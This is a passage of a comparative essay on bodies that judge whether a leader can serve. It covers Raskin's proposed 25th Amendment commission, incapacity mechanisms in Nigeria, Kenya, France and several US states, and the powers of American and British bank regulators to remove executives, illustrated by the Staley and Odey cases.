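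A second objection is that the bill puts the commission "in the legislative branch". The Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped Congress from giving itself or its agents power over how the other branches carry out the law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it struck down a law that let an official whom Congress could remove decide which spending cuts the president had to make. In 1991 it struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto the decisions of the authority running Washington's airports. The Senate committee that approved the 25th Amendment had similar concerns, and preferred the Cabinet as a formula that would work "without upsetting the fundamental checks and balances" between the branches.

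Abrams answered separation-of-powers objections of this kind by pointing out that Section 4 already gives Congress a role, since Congress settles contested cases and it alone can create the other body. This is partly persuasive. The amendment's drafters did not want to exclude Congress, but they gave it a role at the end of the process, judging a dispute between the president and people who worked with him. Raskin's bill would also have Congress order the examination, and its leaders would choose members of the commission that carries it out. Each step is defensible under Section 4, but a president's lawyers would object to the combination.

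Congress would order an examination by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. This also raises a problem under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Court held that Congress generally cannot change anyone's legal rights or duties without sending the president a measure to sign. Raskin's bill probably survives this objection because the resolution gives orders only to the commission, and the president can refuse to be examined without penalty. If a later version required him to cooperate, as critics who find the bill too weak might want, its sponsors would have to find another way to start the process.

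Congress could easily remove one of these arguments by deleting the words "in the legislative branch" from the bill. The commission needs an independent budget and staff, but Section 4 does not require it to be part of Congress.

In 1993 the Supreme Court declined to review how the Senate had tried an impeached judge, because the Constitution left the matter to the Senate. Courts might treat a finding of inability the same way. But whether Congress had validly created the commission is a more ordinary legal question, and a president who had just lost his powers would certainly ask the courts to answer it. A vice president worried about such a challenge could ask eight department heads to sign the declaration as well, assuming they kept their own power to act, but a vice president with their support would not need the commission. The legal doubt would therefore matter most when the Cabinet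 had refused to act, which is the situation the commission is meant for.

### Would the public accept its verdict?

Voters would not elect the commission's members to that job, yet the members would help take power from a president whom tens of millions had elected. The Cabinet is also unelected, though, and the vice president who took over would have been on the president's ticket.

Still, people might accept the same decision from one group and not from another. McCarthy asked two scholars of the amendment about this in 2020. Brian Kalt, a law professor at Michigan State University, said Raskin and others thought the Cabinet was too much "under the president's thumb", and that an independent group would not feel so constrained. Joel Goldstein, an emeritus law professor at Saint Louis University, agreed that loyalty could stop a Cabinet from acting when it should. But he said many members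 of Congress in the 1960s thought a Cabinet decision would have more legitimacy, and worried that others could use an independent body to harass a president.

The president's own supporters most need convincing. They would have good reason to believe eight department heads, because he chose them and they would be giving up their patron. They would have much less reason to believe nine commissioners if these were the other party's eight appointees and the chair. A finding would be nearly as convincing as the Cabinet's if four or five appointees of the president's party also voted for it. The bill could require, say, at least two votes from each party's appointees. The president's party could then block a finding if seven of its eight appointees refused to support it. But a contested case needs many votes from his party in Congress anyway, so a finding without any support from its appointees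 would be unlikely to last beyond three weeks.

Raskin says that public trust in Trump's ability to do the job has dropped to "unprecedented lows". Even if he is right, someone can think the president is failing and still object to a commission of party appointees saying so. Voters who doubted Biden in 2024 could act on their doubts without a panel because an election was coming, and he withdrew from the race in July.

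Congress has also been reluctant to set a standard for itself. In June 2026, Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Washington Democrat, offered an amendment directing the Office of Congressional Conduct, which looks into ethics complaints against House members, to develop a mental acuity standard for members, covering their ability to do the job "unimpeded by significant irreversible cognitive impairment". She said her constituents believed staff rather than elected members were running Congress. The Spokesman-Review's *Gluesenkamp Perez motions to create mental acuity standard for lawmakers* reports that the amendment failed by voice vote, so there is no record of who opposed it. A similar effort failed the year before.

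There are reasons to treat the two jobs differently, since one confused representative out of 435 can do far less harm than a confused president and faces the voters every two years. But a president ordered by Congress to undergo an examination would certainly bring up the vote. Gluesenkamp Perez's wording is more specific than Raskin's. A neurologist can look for "significant irreversible cognitive impairment," whereas Raskin's fourth ground covers any condition or contingency. Members could more easily defend an examination of the president if they had first accepted one for themselves.

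### Diagnosis without examination

In April 2026, the day before Raskin introduced his bill, four psychiatrists wrote to congressional leaders about Trump. Common Dreams' *'We Are at a Dangerous Precipice'* quotes their warning that his behaviour and rhetoric had "crossed a threshold" and required immediate attention from both parties. They wrote that mental health experts had identified a "Dark Triad" of traits in him (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) in dozens of independent assessments. In May, 36 doctors and mental health professionals issued their own statement about Trump.

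The Goldwater Rule against such statements came out of the 1964 election, when *Fact* magazine asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 of them said he was not. Many also offered diagnoses, though they had never met him. Goldwater sued the magazine for libel and won, and the American Psychiatric Association adopted the rule in 1973. Members may still discuss psychiatry in general terms, but they may give an opinion on a public figure only if they have examined the person and have permission. In 2017, early in Trump's first term, the association reaffirmed the rule and clarified that it covers comments on a public figure's behaviour as well as formal diagnoses.

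Psychiatrists who break the rule usually argue that they have a duty to warn, and that a president's public life offers far more evidence than an hour in a consulting room. The second argument has some force for personality, since people can behave well for an hour, but less for dementia, which doctors diagnose through tests, scans and medical history. Doctors who volunteer to sign a letter about a president are also not a fair sample of their profession, and dozens of assessments drawn from the same speeches and posts are not really independent.

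Even if the four psychiatrists are right about Trump's personality, that might not amount to inability. The Dark Triad is a concept from personality research, not itself a psychiatric diagnosis. Its traits are usually stable through adult life, so a president who has them now probably had them when voters chose him. Raskin's bill requires an impairment so serious that the president lacks the understanding or capacity to do his job, and many ruthless and self-centred people understand their jobs well.

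A president's posts can be just as hard to interpret. *We Need to Talk About the 25th Amendment* (Kinzinger, 2026) describes an AI-generated video that Trump posted during the war with Iran. It showed explosions on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, with a caption saying the island was "being blown to smithereens". The American strikes that day were more than 400 miles away. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman and Air Force pilot, notes that he is not a doctor. If Trump believed the video was real, that would be a serious symptom. If he knew it was false, it was propaganda or a joke, and a matter for voters and Congress. Nobody can tell which by watching the video, so someone would have to question him.

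The commission's doctors could do that, if the president agreed. But the bill doesn't keep people who have written letters to Congress off the commission. Any of the four psychiatrists could take one of the Democratic seats, and a doctor who had said on television that Trump was perfectly healthy could take a Republican one. The sponsors could bar anyone who has publicly given an opinion on the sitting president's health. This would exclude some well-qualified people, but plenty of psychiatrists and neurologists have never commented on a president.

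Careless certificates are a real danger. In Tunisia in 1987, Prime Minister Zine El Abidine Ben Ali used doctors' certificates to depose President Habib Bourguiba and then ruled for 23 years.

### After the November 2026 elections

After the Democratic victory, Raskin would normally become chairman of the House Judiciary Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, because he has been its senior Democrat. He could then hold hearings on the bill and send it to the House floor. The hearings might be more useful than the vote, because Congress wrote the amendment without hearing from doctors. Former White House physicians from both parties could describe what they were able to report and what they kept to themselves. Raskin could also ask Trump's physician to testify. Raskin told Raw Story that Republicans had set the precedent when they demanded testimony from Biden's doctor.

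Trump's veto and the need for JD Vance's agreement are still obstacles, as they were before the vote.

But the election strengthens one Republican objection. In April 2026, Republicans controlled both houses and could have voted down any order to examine Trump. From January, Democrats could pass one without Republican votes. A bill that takes effect at once would therefore give one party the power to order examinations of a president from the other for the last two years of his term. Starting the commission only after the next inauguration would meet this objection too, because neither party yet knows who will be president then. To make that change, Raskin would only need to delete the first round of appointments from the bill.

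## Panels and courts that already judge leaders: Nigeria, Kenya, France and two American states

Several other constitutions already name a body to judge whether a leader can serve. Nigeria has a panel of doctors, and Kenya has a five-member tribunal that includes three doctors. France leaves the question to its Constitutional Council, and Indiana leaves it to its Supreme Court. California has a commission that decides only whether the question should go to court. Events have tested the arrangements in Nigeria, Indiana and California, and the results depended mostly on who had the power to start the process.

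### Nigeria's medical panel

Section 144 of the Nigerian Constitution sets out how a president or vice-president can be removed for permanent incapacity. To remove a president, two-thirds of all the members of the cabinet, the Federal Executive Council, must first declare him incapable of doing his job. The president of the Senate then appoints five doctors, including the president's personal physician. If they certify that an infirmity of body or mind has made him "permanently incapable", the leaders of the two houses publish a notice in the government gazette, and he loses office that day.

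The ministers cannot remove a president for incapacity unless the panel of doctors confirms their declaration. But section 144 sets no deadlines, does not say how many of the five doctors must agree, and does not require the president to see them. It also covers only permanent incapacity. For a shorter illness or absence, section 145 as it stood in 2009 let the vice president act as president only if the president wrote to the leaders of the National Assembly.

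President Umaru Yar'Adua entered a hospital in Saudi Arabia with a heart condition on 23 November 2009. He sent no letter handing over power, so Vice President Goodluck Jonathan had no formal authority to take over, and Nigerians began to argue about whether the government's decisions were legal. According to Capital FM's *Nigeria court rules on president* (2010), the cabinet resisted opposition demands to act and insisted that Yar'Adua was in full possession of his faculties.

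In January 2010 the dispute reached the Federal High Court. JURIST's *Nigeria court rules VP may take executive powers in president's absence* (2010) reports that a judge let Jonathan exercise executive powers on the president's behalf but refused to have him sworn in as acting president. On 22 January, in a case brought by a former lawmaker, Judge Dan Abutu gave the ministers 14 days to decide whether Yar'Adua's long absence amounted to permanent incapacity, which is how Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reported the question. Ripples Nigeria later reported that they were to hear five doctors first, including the president's own. This sensibly reversed the order in section 144, which brings in the doctors only after the ministers have voted.

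Nigeria's ministers took only five days to decide. Mail & Guardian's *Nigeria Cabinet backs ailing Yar'Adua* (2010) reports that they resolved unanimously that President Yar'Adua was still capable of holding office, and that he had appointed many of them. Their resolution meant that the medical panel in section 144 of the constitution would not meet, because its job is to verify a declaration of incapacity.

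The ministers may have believed their own resolution, since permanent incapacity is a demanding standard and many people with heart conditions recover. But they had not seen Yar'Adua at work for two months, they owed him their jobs, and no independent panel checked their opinion. He came home in late February, never resumed his duties, and died on 5 May.

The Nigerian Bar Association asked the court to make Yar'Adua write the letter that would transfer his powers, but Abutu refused. According to SaharaReporters (2010), he also held that the constitution did not allow anyone to leave the presidency in abeyance, although something close to that had happened.

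The National Assembly ended the deadlock on 9 February by voting to make Jonathan acting president. JURIST's *Nigeria VP takes over for ailing president after parliamentary vote* (2010) notes that the motion would return power to Yar'Adua when he recovered. Neither section 144 nor section 145 authorised the vote, so the Assembly relied on the "doctrine of necessity", which holds that an act without legal authority can be valid if the state cannot otherwise function. This was probably the best option available, but a less scrupulous parliament could use the same argument against a healthy president.

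Later in 2010 Nigeria amended section 145. If a president fails to send the letter within 21 days, a simple majority in each house can now make the vice president acting president. This would have dealt with Yar'Adua's absence before Christmas 2009. The amendment did not change section 144, so ministers still have to act before any doctor can judge whether a president is permanently incapable. The Nigerian Constitution has the same rule for state governors, which requires two-thirds of a governor's own executive council to act first.

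The question returned in 2017, when President Muhammadu Buhari spent more than three months in London for medical treatment. The campaign group Concerned Nigerians called on the National Assembly to amend section 144 (SaharaReporters, 2017). Buhari, unlike Yar'Adua, had written the letter that let his vice president act in his place, so the country avoided another crisis, but only because the president cooperated.

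### Kenya and France

Kenyans adopted a new constitution in August 2010, three months after Yar'Adua's death, and it gives ministers no part in judging a president's capacity. Under article 144, which the Kenya Law Reform Commission publishes as *Removal of President on grounds of incapacity*, a member of the National Assembly can propose an investigation of the president's "physical or mental capacity" with the support of a quarter of all members (88 of 349). A majority of all members (175) must then vote for it.

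In Kenya, the Speaker has two days to notify the chief justice, who then has seven days to appoint a tribunal of five. The medical regulator nominates three doctors, the legal regulator nominates a lawyer, and the president nominates the fifth member. If the president is too ill to choose, a member of his family chooses for him. The tribunal reports within 14 days, and the Speaker must put the report before the Assembly within seven more days. If the tribunal finds the president capable, nobody can appeal. If it finds him incapable, he loses his office only if a majority of all members of the Assembly ratifies the report.

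The tribunal can clear a president, but it cannot remove him by itself. This protects a healthy president from a hostile legislature better than Raskin's bill does, because the politicians who order the inquiry do not choose the tribunal. The president's nominee serves as his witness inside the tribunal but holds only one of its five seats. The design does much less about an Assembly that is loyal to a sick president, because the majority that passes his budget can refuse to start the process.

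The Kenyan process is also slow. The president keeps his powers throughout, and up to 30 days can pass between the Assembly's vote and the tabling of the report. Article 147 has the deputy president act as president when the president is "temporarily incapacitated", but it does not say who decides that. A president in a coma could not object to the deputy taking over, but a confused one who insisted he was well could stay in charge for a month.

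Kenya's tribunal on presidential incapacity has apparently never sat. Kenyans who want to remove President William Ruto have mostly complained about things other than his capacity. The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenyan protesters are demanding President Ruto be removed* explains that incapacity and impeachment are the only legal routes, and that a 2023 campaign to collect 10 million signatures against him had no constitutional force.

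In France, judges rather than doctors decide whether a president is incapacitated. Under article 7 of the 1958 constitution, the government, meaning the prime minister and the other ministers, can ask the Constitutional Council to find that the president is incapacitated. The Council decides by a majority of all its members. The president of the Senate then takes over, without the power to dissolve the National Assembly or call a referendum. If the Council declares the incapacity permanent, voters normally elect a new president 20 to 35 days later. The article does not define incapacity, require medical evidence or set a deadline for the Council's decision.

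The president, the president of the National Assembly and the president of the Senate each choose three of the Council's nine appointed members, who serve a single nine-year term. They are more independent than ministers because the president cannot dismiss them. But they cannot judge a president's capacity until the ministers ask, and ministers have never done so. The Council has used article 7 only to record that the presidency was vacant, after Charles de Gaulle resigned in 1969 and Georges Pompidou died in 1974. Pompidou had been visibly ill with a blood disease for months, and his government left him in office until he died.

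François Mitterrand's last years in office complicate the comparison with Nigeria. He learned he had prostate cancer soon after he took office in 1981 and hid it for more than a decade. His physician, Claude Gubler, later wrote that by late 1994 Mitterrand could no longer do his job. The ministers then belonged to the opposing camp and had no reason to protect him, but they did not go to the Council. The prime minister, Édouard Balladur, was about to run for president himself, so a referral would have looked like a coup. Gubler's opinion is open to challenge, and he published it only after Mitterrand's death. But if he was right, political opponents can be as reluctant to start the process as friends, particularly when the doctor keeps quiet.

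### Indiana's Supreme Court

Indiana amended its constitution in 1978, after Richard Nixon's resignation prompted state officials to think about orderly succession. Under article 5 of the Indiana Constitution, the Speaker of the state House and the president pro tempore of the state Senate can jointly file a statement suggesting that the governor is unable to do his job. The state Supreme Court must meet within 48 hours to decide, and its decision is final. If the governor later files a declaration that he has recovered, the court meets again within 48 hours.

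Governor Frank O'Bannon had a massive stroke on Monday 8 September 2003 at a conference in Chicago, and doctors put him in a drug-induced coma. On Wednesday the two legislative leaders, from different parties, spoke to his wife and then filed their statement. Ball State Daily News' *Court transfers power to Kernan* (2003) reports that the justices met in private for 69 minutes before approving the transfer to Lieutenant Governor Joseph Kernan.

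The Indiana Supreme Court's *In Re Temporary Disability of Governor O'Bannon* (2003) shows how little the five justices had to decide. They had a document from O'Bannon's physician and a letter from his chief counsel saying that the family supported the transfer of power to Lieutenant Governor Kernan, and they found "no basis for doubt or dispute". O'Bannon remained governor and kept his salary while Kernan acted for him. The justices also backdated their finding to 9:30 on the Monday morning and ratified everything Kernan had done since then, covering the two days before anyone filed a statement. O'Bannon died on 13 September.

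Pew Charitable Trusts' *O'Bannon's death puts focus on transition procedures* (2003) credits the smooth transfer of power to Indiana's clear rules and notes that many states have never tested theirs. The rules did help, but the leaders' agreement also owed something to luck, because each party controlled one chamber that year. Robert Garton, the Senate leader, was a Republican, and Patrick Bauer, the Speaker, was a Democrat (Indiana Daily Student, *Amendment enables state power shift*, 2003). In most of the years since, Republicans have held both chambers and the governor's office, so a governor could have avoided the court if his allies did not want to embarrass him.

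Nobody knows how Indiana's Supreme Court would handle a governor who contested the case with a lawyer and a favourable medical report. Raftery (2010), in *Gubernatorial Removal and State Supreme Courts*, found that half the states give their highest court or its chief justice a role in deciding whether a governor can serve, and that O'Bannon's case appeared to be the only time a court had actually transferred power. He doubts that these courts are the right place for a contested case, because they normally review a trial judge's findings and rarely hear witnesses or gather evidence themselves. Georgia's court must hear at least three doctors, including a psychiatrist, and New Hampshire's must decide on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whichever side is more likely to be right. Indiana's constitution has no rule about evidence.

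In December 2008, Illinois attorney general Lisa Madigan asked the state's Supreme Court to declare Governor Rod Blagojevich unable to serve. The case did not concern illness; federal agents had arrested him on corruption charges. Madigan argued that "disability" in the Illinois constitution covered anything that made a governor "unable or unfit". Raftery notes that the two words can mean different things. A corrupt governor may be unfit for his post but able to do the work. Within a week the court refused to take the case, and the legislature impeached and removed Blagojevich the following month. If the court had accepted Madigan's reading, judges could have removed a governor for misconduct without the trial that impeachment requires.

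### California's Commission on the Governorship

The California Supreme Court has sole authority to decide whether a governor is temporarily disabled, but it can take up the question only when a special commission petitions it. The California Government Code's *Commission on the Governorship* (2005) gives the commission five members: the leaders of the two legislative chambers, the heads of the state's two university systems, and the director of finance, whom the governor appoints. Three members must vote to petition the court. The commission can investigate before it votes, but it has no doctors among its members.

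The commission's one well-known case arose in March 1979, when Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat, spent 40 hours out of the state on a trip to Washington. Californians elect the governor and lieutenant governor separately, and Brown's lieutenant governor, Mike Curb, was a Republican. While Brown was away, Curb appointed Armand Arabian as presiding justice of an appeal court, although he knew that Brown had chosen someone else. Brown came back, withdrew the appointment and made his own. Both Brown and the commission went to the state Supreme Court, and the commission asked it to define when a governor is "absent from the state" and to set standards for future cases.

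The majority in the Supreme Court of California's *In re Governorship* (1979) held that absence meant physical absence, however short, so Curb had been entitled to make the appointment. It also held that Brown had been entitled to withdraw it, because a separate commission had not yet confirmed Arabian. The court declined to set general standards because it could settle only disputes that had actually arisen. One justice, Frank Newman, agreed with the result but thought that being in Washington did not disable a governor who had a telephone. He would have asked whether an absence, an illness or a breakdown in communications had really stopped the governor from doing his job. This test is close to what most writers on the 25th Amendment mean by inability, and it would have been a better rule for California.

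Two other parts of the ruling matter more for a sick governor. Brown had argued that a lieutenant governor could not take over until the commission had petitioned the court and won. The majority disagreed because waiting could leave the state with nobody in charge, so a lieutenant governor who believes the governor is disabled can act first. The court also noted that the constitution gives a governor no standing to raise a question of disability. The drafters had added that rule at the request of the governor's office, apparently to prevent harassing lawsuits. But the rule could also hurt governors. If a rival lieutenant governor wrongly declared a governor disabled, the governor would need three votes on the commission before he could challenge it.

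The commission seems never to have dealt with an illness. Bellamy wrote in 2000 that no state had yet tested its disability commission, and Raftery's survey ten years later mentioned only the 1979 case for California.

### Governors who stayed in office

Bellamy's study also describes governors who became seriously ill in states where the law was weak or nobody used it. Henry Horner of Illinois had a serious heart attack in November 1938 and convalesced in Florida for more than four months while the lieutenant governor acted for him. Horner's powers returned automatically when he came home, although he rarely went to his office. The day before a primary election in April 1940, the lieutenant governor proclaimed himself acting governor. The secretary of state and the attorney general told officials to ignore him, and he lost the primary. Horner's secretary filed a certificate of disability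 on 5 October, and Horner died the next day. Raftery adds that the Speaker of the state House had suggested that the auditor refuse to pay Horner's salary, which would have forced Horner to prove in court that he could still serve.

In 1959, the family of Louisiana governor Earl Long had him committed to psychiatric hospitals after he gave an incoherent, obscene speech to the legislature. From a state hospital, he arranged by telephone to replace the head of the hospital board with an ally, who then replaced the superintendent. The new superintendent let Long out about an hour before a judge was due to hear his case. The attorney general still certified that Long was unable to serve, but the secretary of state refused to sign the papers and the lieutenant governor did not want the job. Any panel whose members a governor can dismiss, even indirectly, would be vulnerable to the same kind of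 interference.

The politics were friendlier in Kentucky. Governor John Y. Brown had heart surgery in June 1983, and within days complications left him heavily sedated. Lieutenant Governor Martha Layne Collins first said through a spokesman that she would act only in a crisis. When Brown did not improve, she asked a retired chief justice for an opinion, and he concluded that Brown was disabled. She became acting governor on 2 July and gave the powers back when Brown left hospital on 24 July. Kentucky law did not provide for this process. Brown's aides were annoyed, but their party had already nominated Collins to succeed him, so she had little to gain by pushing him out early.

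Some illnesses and injuries never raised a real question of inability. A gunman paralysed George Wallace of Alabama in 1972, and he served until 1979. Alabama's Supreme Court can intervene only if a governor is of "unsound mind", and nobody petitioned it. Alabama also transfers a governor's powers after 20 days outside the state, whatever the governor's condition, and Wallace lost his while in hospital elsewhere. He regained them in July when he stopped in Alabama on his way to the Democratic convention and spoke to a crowd at the airport for 20 minutes. Ella Grasso of Connecticut ran her state from a hospital room during treatment for cancer, then announced her resignation when she judged, apparently correctly, that she could no longer continue.

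### Who controls the trigger

The five bodies differ in almost every respect, including who controls the trigger, the act that sets a panel to work.

| | Who starts the process | Who judges | Standard | Time limit | Effect | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, section 144 | Two-thirds of the ministers | Five doctors, including the president's own | Permanently incapable | None | President loses office | Ministers declared Yar'Adua capable in 2010, so no panel met |
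| Kenya, article 144 | Majority of the National Assembly | Three doctors, a lawyer and the president's nominee | Incapable of performing the functions of office | 14 days to report | Loses office if the Assembly ratifies | Apparently none |
| France, article 7 | The government | Constitutional Council | Incapacity, undefined | None | Senate president takes over, with an election if permanent | None for illness |
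| Indiana, article 5 | Speaker and Senate leader together | State Supreme Court | Unable to discharge powers and duties | Court meets within 48 hours | Lieutenant governor acts until the governor recovers | O'Bannon, 2003 |
| California, article V | Three of five commissioners | State Supreme Court | Temporary disability, undefined | None | Lieutenant governor acts until the disability ends | Absence from the state, 1979 |

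An independent panel is useless if the leader's loyalists decide whether to call it. Nigeria is the clearest evidence, because the law provided for a panel of doctors and the ministers did not call on it. This is only one case, but the French record points the same way, since ministers left Pompidou in office while he was dying. Abrams's proposal has a milder version of the same problem, because it relies on the president's physician to call the committee.

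Indiana avoided this problem in 2003 because the governor could not dismiss the people who filed the statement. It was also an easy case, since the governor was in a coma, his family agreed and nobody objected. In the harder cases, such as Yar'Adua's, Horner's and Long's, no independent body ruled on the leader's health. Supporters of panels can cite Indiana as evidence that a court can act quickly, but it does not show that a court can persuade the public when a leader says he is well.

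Letting a leader's opponents start a case would create another problem, since Curb's 40 hours in charge showed how an ambitious deputy might use temporary power. Alabama lets any two of several senior officials petition its Supreme Court, but excludes whoever is next in line for governor. Connecticut's disability council can begin a case on its own initiative or at the lieutenant governor's request. However, the governor chooses four of the council's nine members, and a finding needs a two-thirds vote, so those four could block one.

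Oregon, which redesigned its system in 2009 after the Blagojevich affair, has the most careful arrangement in Raftery's survey. Any two of five officials can convene a panel: the secretary of state, the treasurer, the leaders of the two legislative chambers and the governor's chief of staff. None of them sits on it. The panel consists of the chief justice, who leads it, one other judge and three doctors. The governor chooses the other judge and one of the doctors. Four of the five panel members must agree to find a governor unable to serve, but three are enough to restore him.

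Iowa requires all three members of its panel to agree, both to find a governor disabled and to let him return, so one stubborn member could keep a healthy governor out of office. Oregon avoids that danger by requiring a different number of votes for each decision, but this also means that two members chosen by a sick governor could keep him in power. Oregon could fix this by letting the governor choose only one member.

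## Financial regulators who judge whether a chief executive is fit

Nigeria's panel of doctors never examined President Yar'Adua because the ministers he had appointed did not ask it to. Bank regulators in the United States and Britain can open a case themselves and order the removal of a private bank's head, even if the board and shareholders object. They judge fitness, which covers honesty and competence as well as health, but their best-known cases are about honesty.

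### Removing a banker in the United States

American regulators' power to remove bankers comes from section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818(e)). The Comptroller of the Currency uses it for national banks, the Federal Reserve for state banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for most other state banks. The power covers controlling shareholders as well as directors, officers and employees, so a banker cannot escape it by giving up his title and running the bank as its owner.

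The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a staff manual, lists three elements the agency must prove: misconduct, its effect, and culpability. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a written agreement with the regulator, running the bank in an unsafe or unsound way, or breaching a fiduciary duty, such as the duty to put the bank's interests first. For effect, the agency must show that the bank has lost money or probably will, that depositors' interests have been or could be harmed, or that the banker gained something. Culpability requires personal dishonesty or "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

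Suppose a bank's chief executive lends a friend's property company more than the legal limit for one borrower, and the company fails. The agency can show misconduct and a loss. If he hid the friendship from his board, he was dishonest, and the agency can remove him. If he was open about it but kept lending after the auditors warned him, the agency could argue that he showed continuing disregard, a standard close to recklessness. If he made an honest mistake about the limit and the property market, the agency would probably have to leave him in his job, however much the bank lost.

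The agency first serves the banker with written notice that it intends to remove him. An administrative law judge then holds a hearing, where the agency must prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence. The agency's leaders make the final decision. An order that follows a hearing generally takes effect 30 days later, which gives the banker time to ask a court to block it. He can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

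In extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to the bank, the banking agency can suspend a chief executive before any hearing, and he has ten days to ask a federal district court to lift the suspension. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment also transfers a president's powers first and lets him contest the decision afterward.

The obvious objection is that the same agency brings the charges and decides them. Congress used to limit this for national banks. Counsel Stack's *Termination of status as insured depository institution*, which records the law's amendments, shows that the Federal Reserve Board decided whether to issue an order in the Comptroller's cases until 2006, when that decision passed to the Comptroller. The courts are still a check, and so is publicity, because in 1990 Congress repealed a rule that kept these hearings private unless the agency chose otherwise.

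An order under section 8(e) bars the banker from every insured bank in the country. He can ask the regulators to lift it, but he must show that he is fit and that his return would not endanger a bank or erode public confidence in it. The FDIC considers how much time has passed, whether he has repaid any losses and what he has done since. Arguing that the original order was wrong is not enough. Under Section 4, the burden is instead on those who want to keep a president from returning.

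### Approval before appointment in Britain

British regulators judge chief executives before they take the job as well as after something goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm must get approval for anyone it wants to appoint to one of its most senior posts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, approves bank chief executives with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct across the industry. When Barclays changed its chief executive in November 2021, it told investors that the successor would take over "subject to regulatory approval", although the board had identified him as its preferred candidate more than a year earlier.

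The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, a page of its rulebook, lists honesty, integrity and reputation, competence and capability, and financial soundness as the most important considerations. Under *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation*, the regulator does not automatically refuse someone with a conviction, though its *Main assessment criteria* (2024) gives particular weight to offences such as fraud and financial crime.

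Once in the job, senior managers must follow written conduct rules, which require them to act with integrity, to be open and cooperative with regulators, and to disclose anything regulators would reasonably expect to know. The FCA can fine managers who break the rules. It can also ban a manager from some or all regulated work if it considers that person not "fit and proper", without proving that anyone lost money. This standard is easier for a regulator to meet than the American test, which always requires some harm or gain.

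### The case against Jes Staley

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. He had spent most of his career at JPMorgan, where he headed the private bank. The financier Jeffrey Epstein was one of its clients. After police arrested Epstein in July 2019 on charges of sex trafficking minors, newspapers wrote about his links with Staley. On 15 August an FCA official called the chairman of Barclays, Nigel Higgins, to ask how the bank had satisfied itself about the relationship.

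Barclays answered by letter on 8 October, writing that Staley had confirmed he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". Staley had read a nearly final draft and told colleagues he was comfortable with the wording. The FCA relied on the letter and decided to take no further action for the time being.

A month later JPMorgan told the FCA that it had found documents about the two men. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain their emails and opened an investigation in December 2019. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley described Epstein in the emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. The two were also in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

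Staley ran the bank for almost two more years while the FCA investigated him. On 29 October 2021 he and Barclays received the two regulators' preliminary conclusions, and three days later he stepped down. Barclays' *Directorate Change* (2021) presents this as an agreement between Staley and the board, which called the outcome disappointing and praised his record. He kept his fixed pay of £2.4 million a year for a 12-month notice period. No regulator ordered Staley out of Barclays, but the preliminary conclusions ended his career there before he had a chance to contest them.

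The formal stages took much longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2022 | The FCA sends Staley a warning notice, and he responds in writing and in person |
| 30 May 2023 | An FCA committee decides to ban him from senior posts and fine him £1,812,800 |
| 26 June 2023 | Staley takes the decision to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court |
| March and April 2025 | A judge and two other members hear the case over 12 days |
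| 26 June 2025 | The Tribunal upholds the ban and cuts the fine to £1,107,306.92 |
| 23 July 2025 | The FCA issues its final notice, after Staley's time to appeal runs out |

The Upper Tribunal's decision in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) explains that the hearing was a complete rehearing, not a review of the FCA's file. The FCA had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. It could use evidence it had found since its own decision, including material from Epstein's estate and Staley's sworn testimony in American litigation.

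The main issue was whether Staley had been reckless, meaning that he knew there was a risk of misleading the FCA and that it was unreasonable to take it. He conceded that taking the risk would have been unreasonable if he had known of it. The FCA did not allege that he had taken part in Epstein's crimes or known of them. Staley argued that the FCA had asked only about those crimes, so "close relationship" in the letter meant one close enough for him to have seen what Epstein was doing.

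The Tribunal decided that no reasonable professional could have read the sentence that way, because it made two separate points. It found that Staley knew the statements were inaccurate and that the risk of misleading the FCA was obvious to him. He had acted without integrity, though not dishonestly in the legal sense, and had broken all three conduct rules the FCA cited.

Staley's lawyers showed that the FCA had kept no adequate record of its calls with Higgins, and the official who made them could not say whether he had asked for the words about a close relationship. The Tribunal criticised the FCA for this because it made the scope of the original question hard to establish. But it also found that even if the question had been as narrow as Staley claimed, an accurate answer would probably have led to further enquiries. A regulator that expects complete candour should take notes of its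 own calls, and with fewer emails in evidence, the FCA might have lost its finding because it had not.

### Why a private company has to comply

These regulators have authority over a private chief executive because the firm needs a licence. A British bank cannot take deposits without authorisation, and the regulators can withdraw it. In the United States, the law that lets regulators remove a bank's chief executive also lets the FDIC terminate the bank's deposit insurance, and few customers would trust an uninsured bank with their money. A board that kept a banned chief executive would therefore risk the whole business.

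The licence matters most when the person under scrutiny owns the firm. Crispin Odey founded and majority-owned the investment company Odey Asset Management. *Examining The Upper Tribunal's Decision In Odey v FCA* (2026), an article by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the company's executive committee gave him a final written warning in February 2021 over sexualised misconduct towards female staff. When the committee began to consider whether he had breached the warning, he used his majority to remove its members. He removed their replacements in March 2022. For a time between the two removals, he was the committee's only member.

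Nobody inside the company could judge Odey, because he could dismiss anyone who tried. Earl Long did much the same in Louisiana when he replaced the head of the hospital board. But Odey could not dismiss the FCA, which decided in March 2025 to ban him from the industry. He told the Upper Tribunal that he had good reasons for removing the committees, but the Tribunal regarded these as a "smokescreen", according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Crispin Odey ban*. It upheld the ban in September 2026.

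The regulator's authority covers only the work it licenses. Staley's ban applies to senior posts in regulated financial work, so he could still run a company in another industry.

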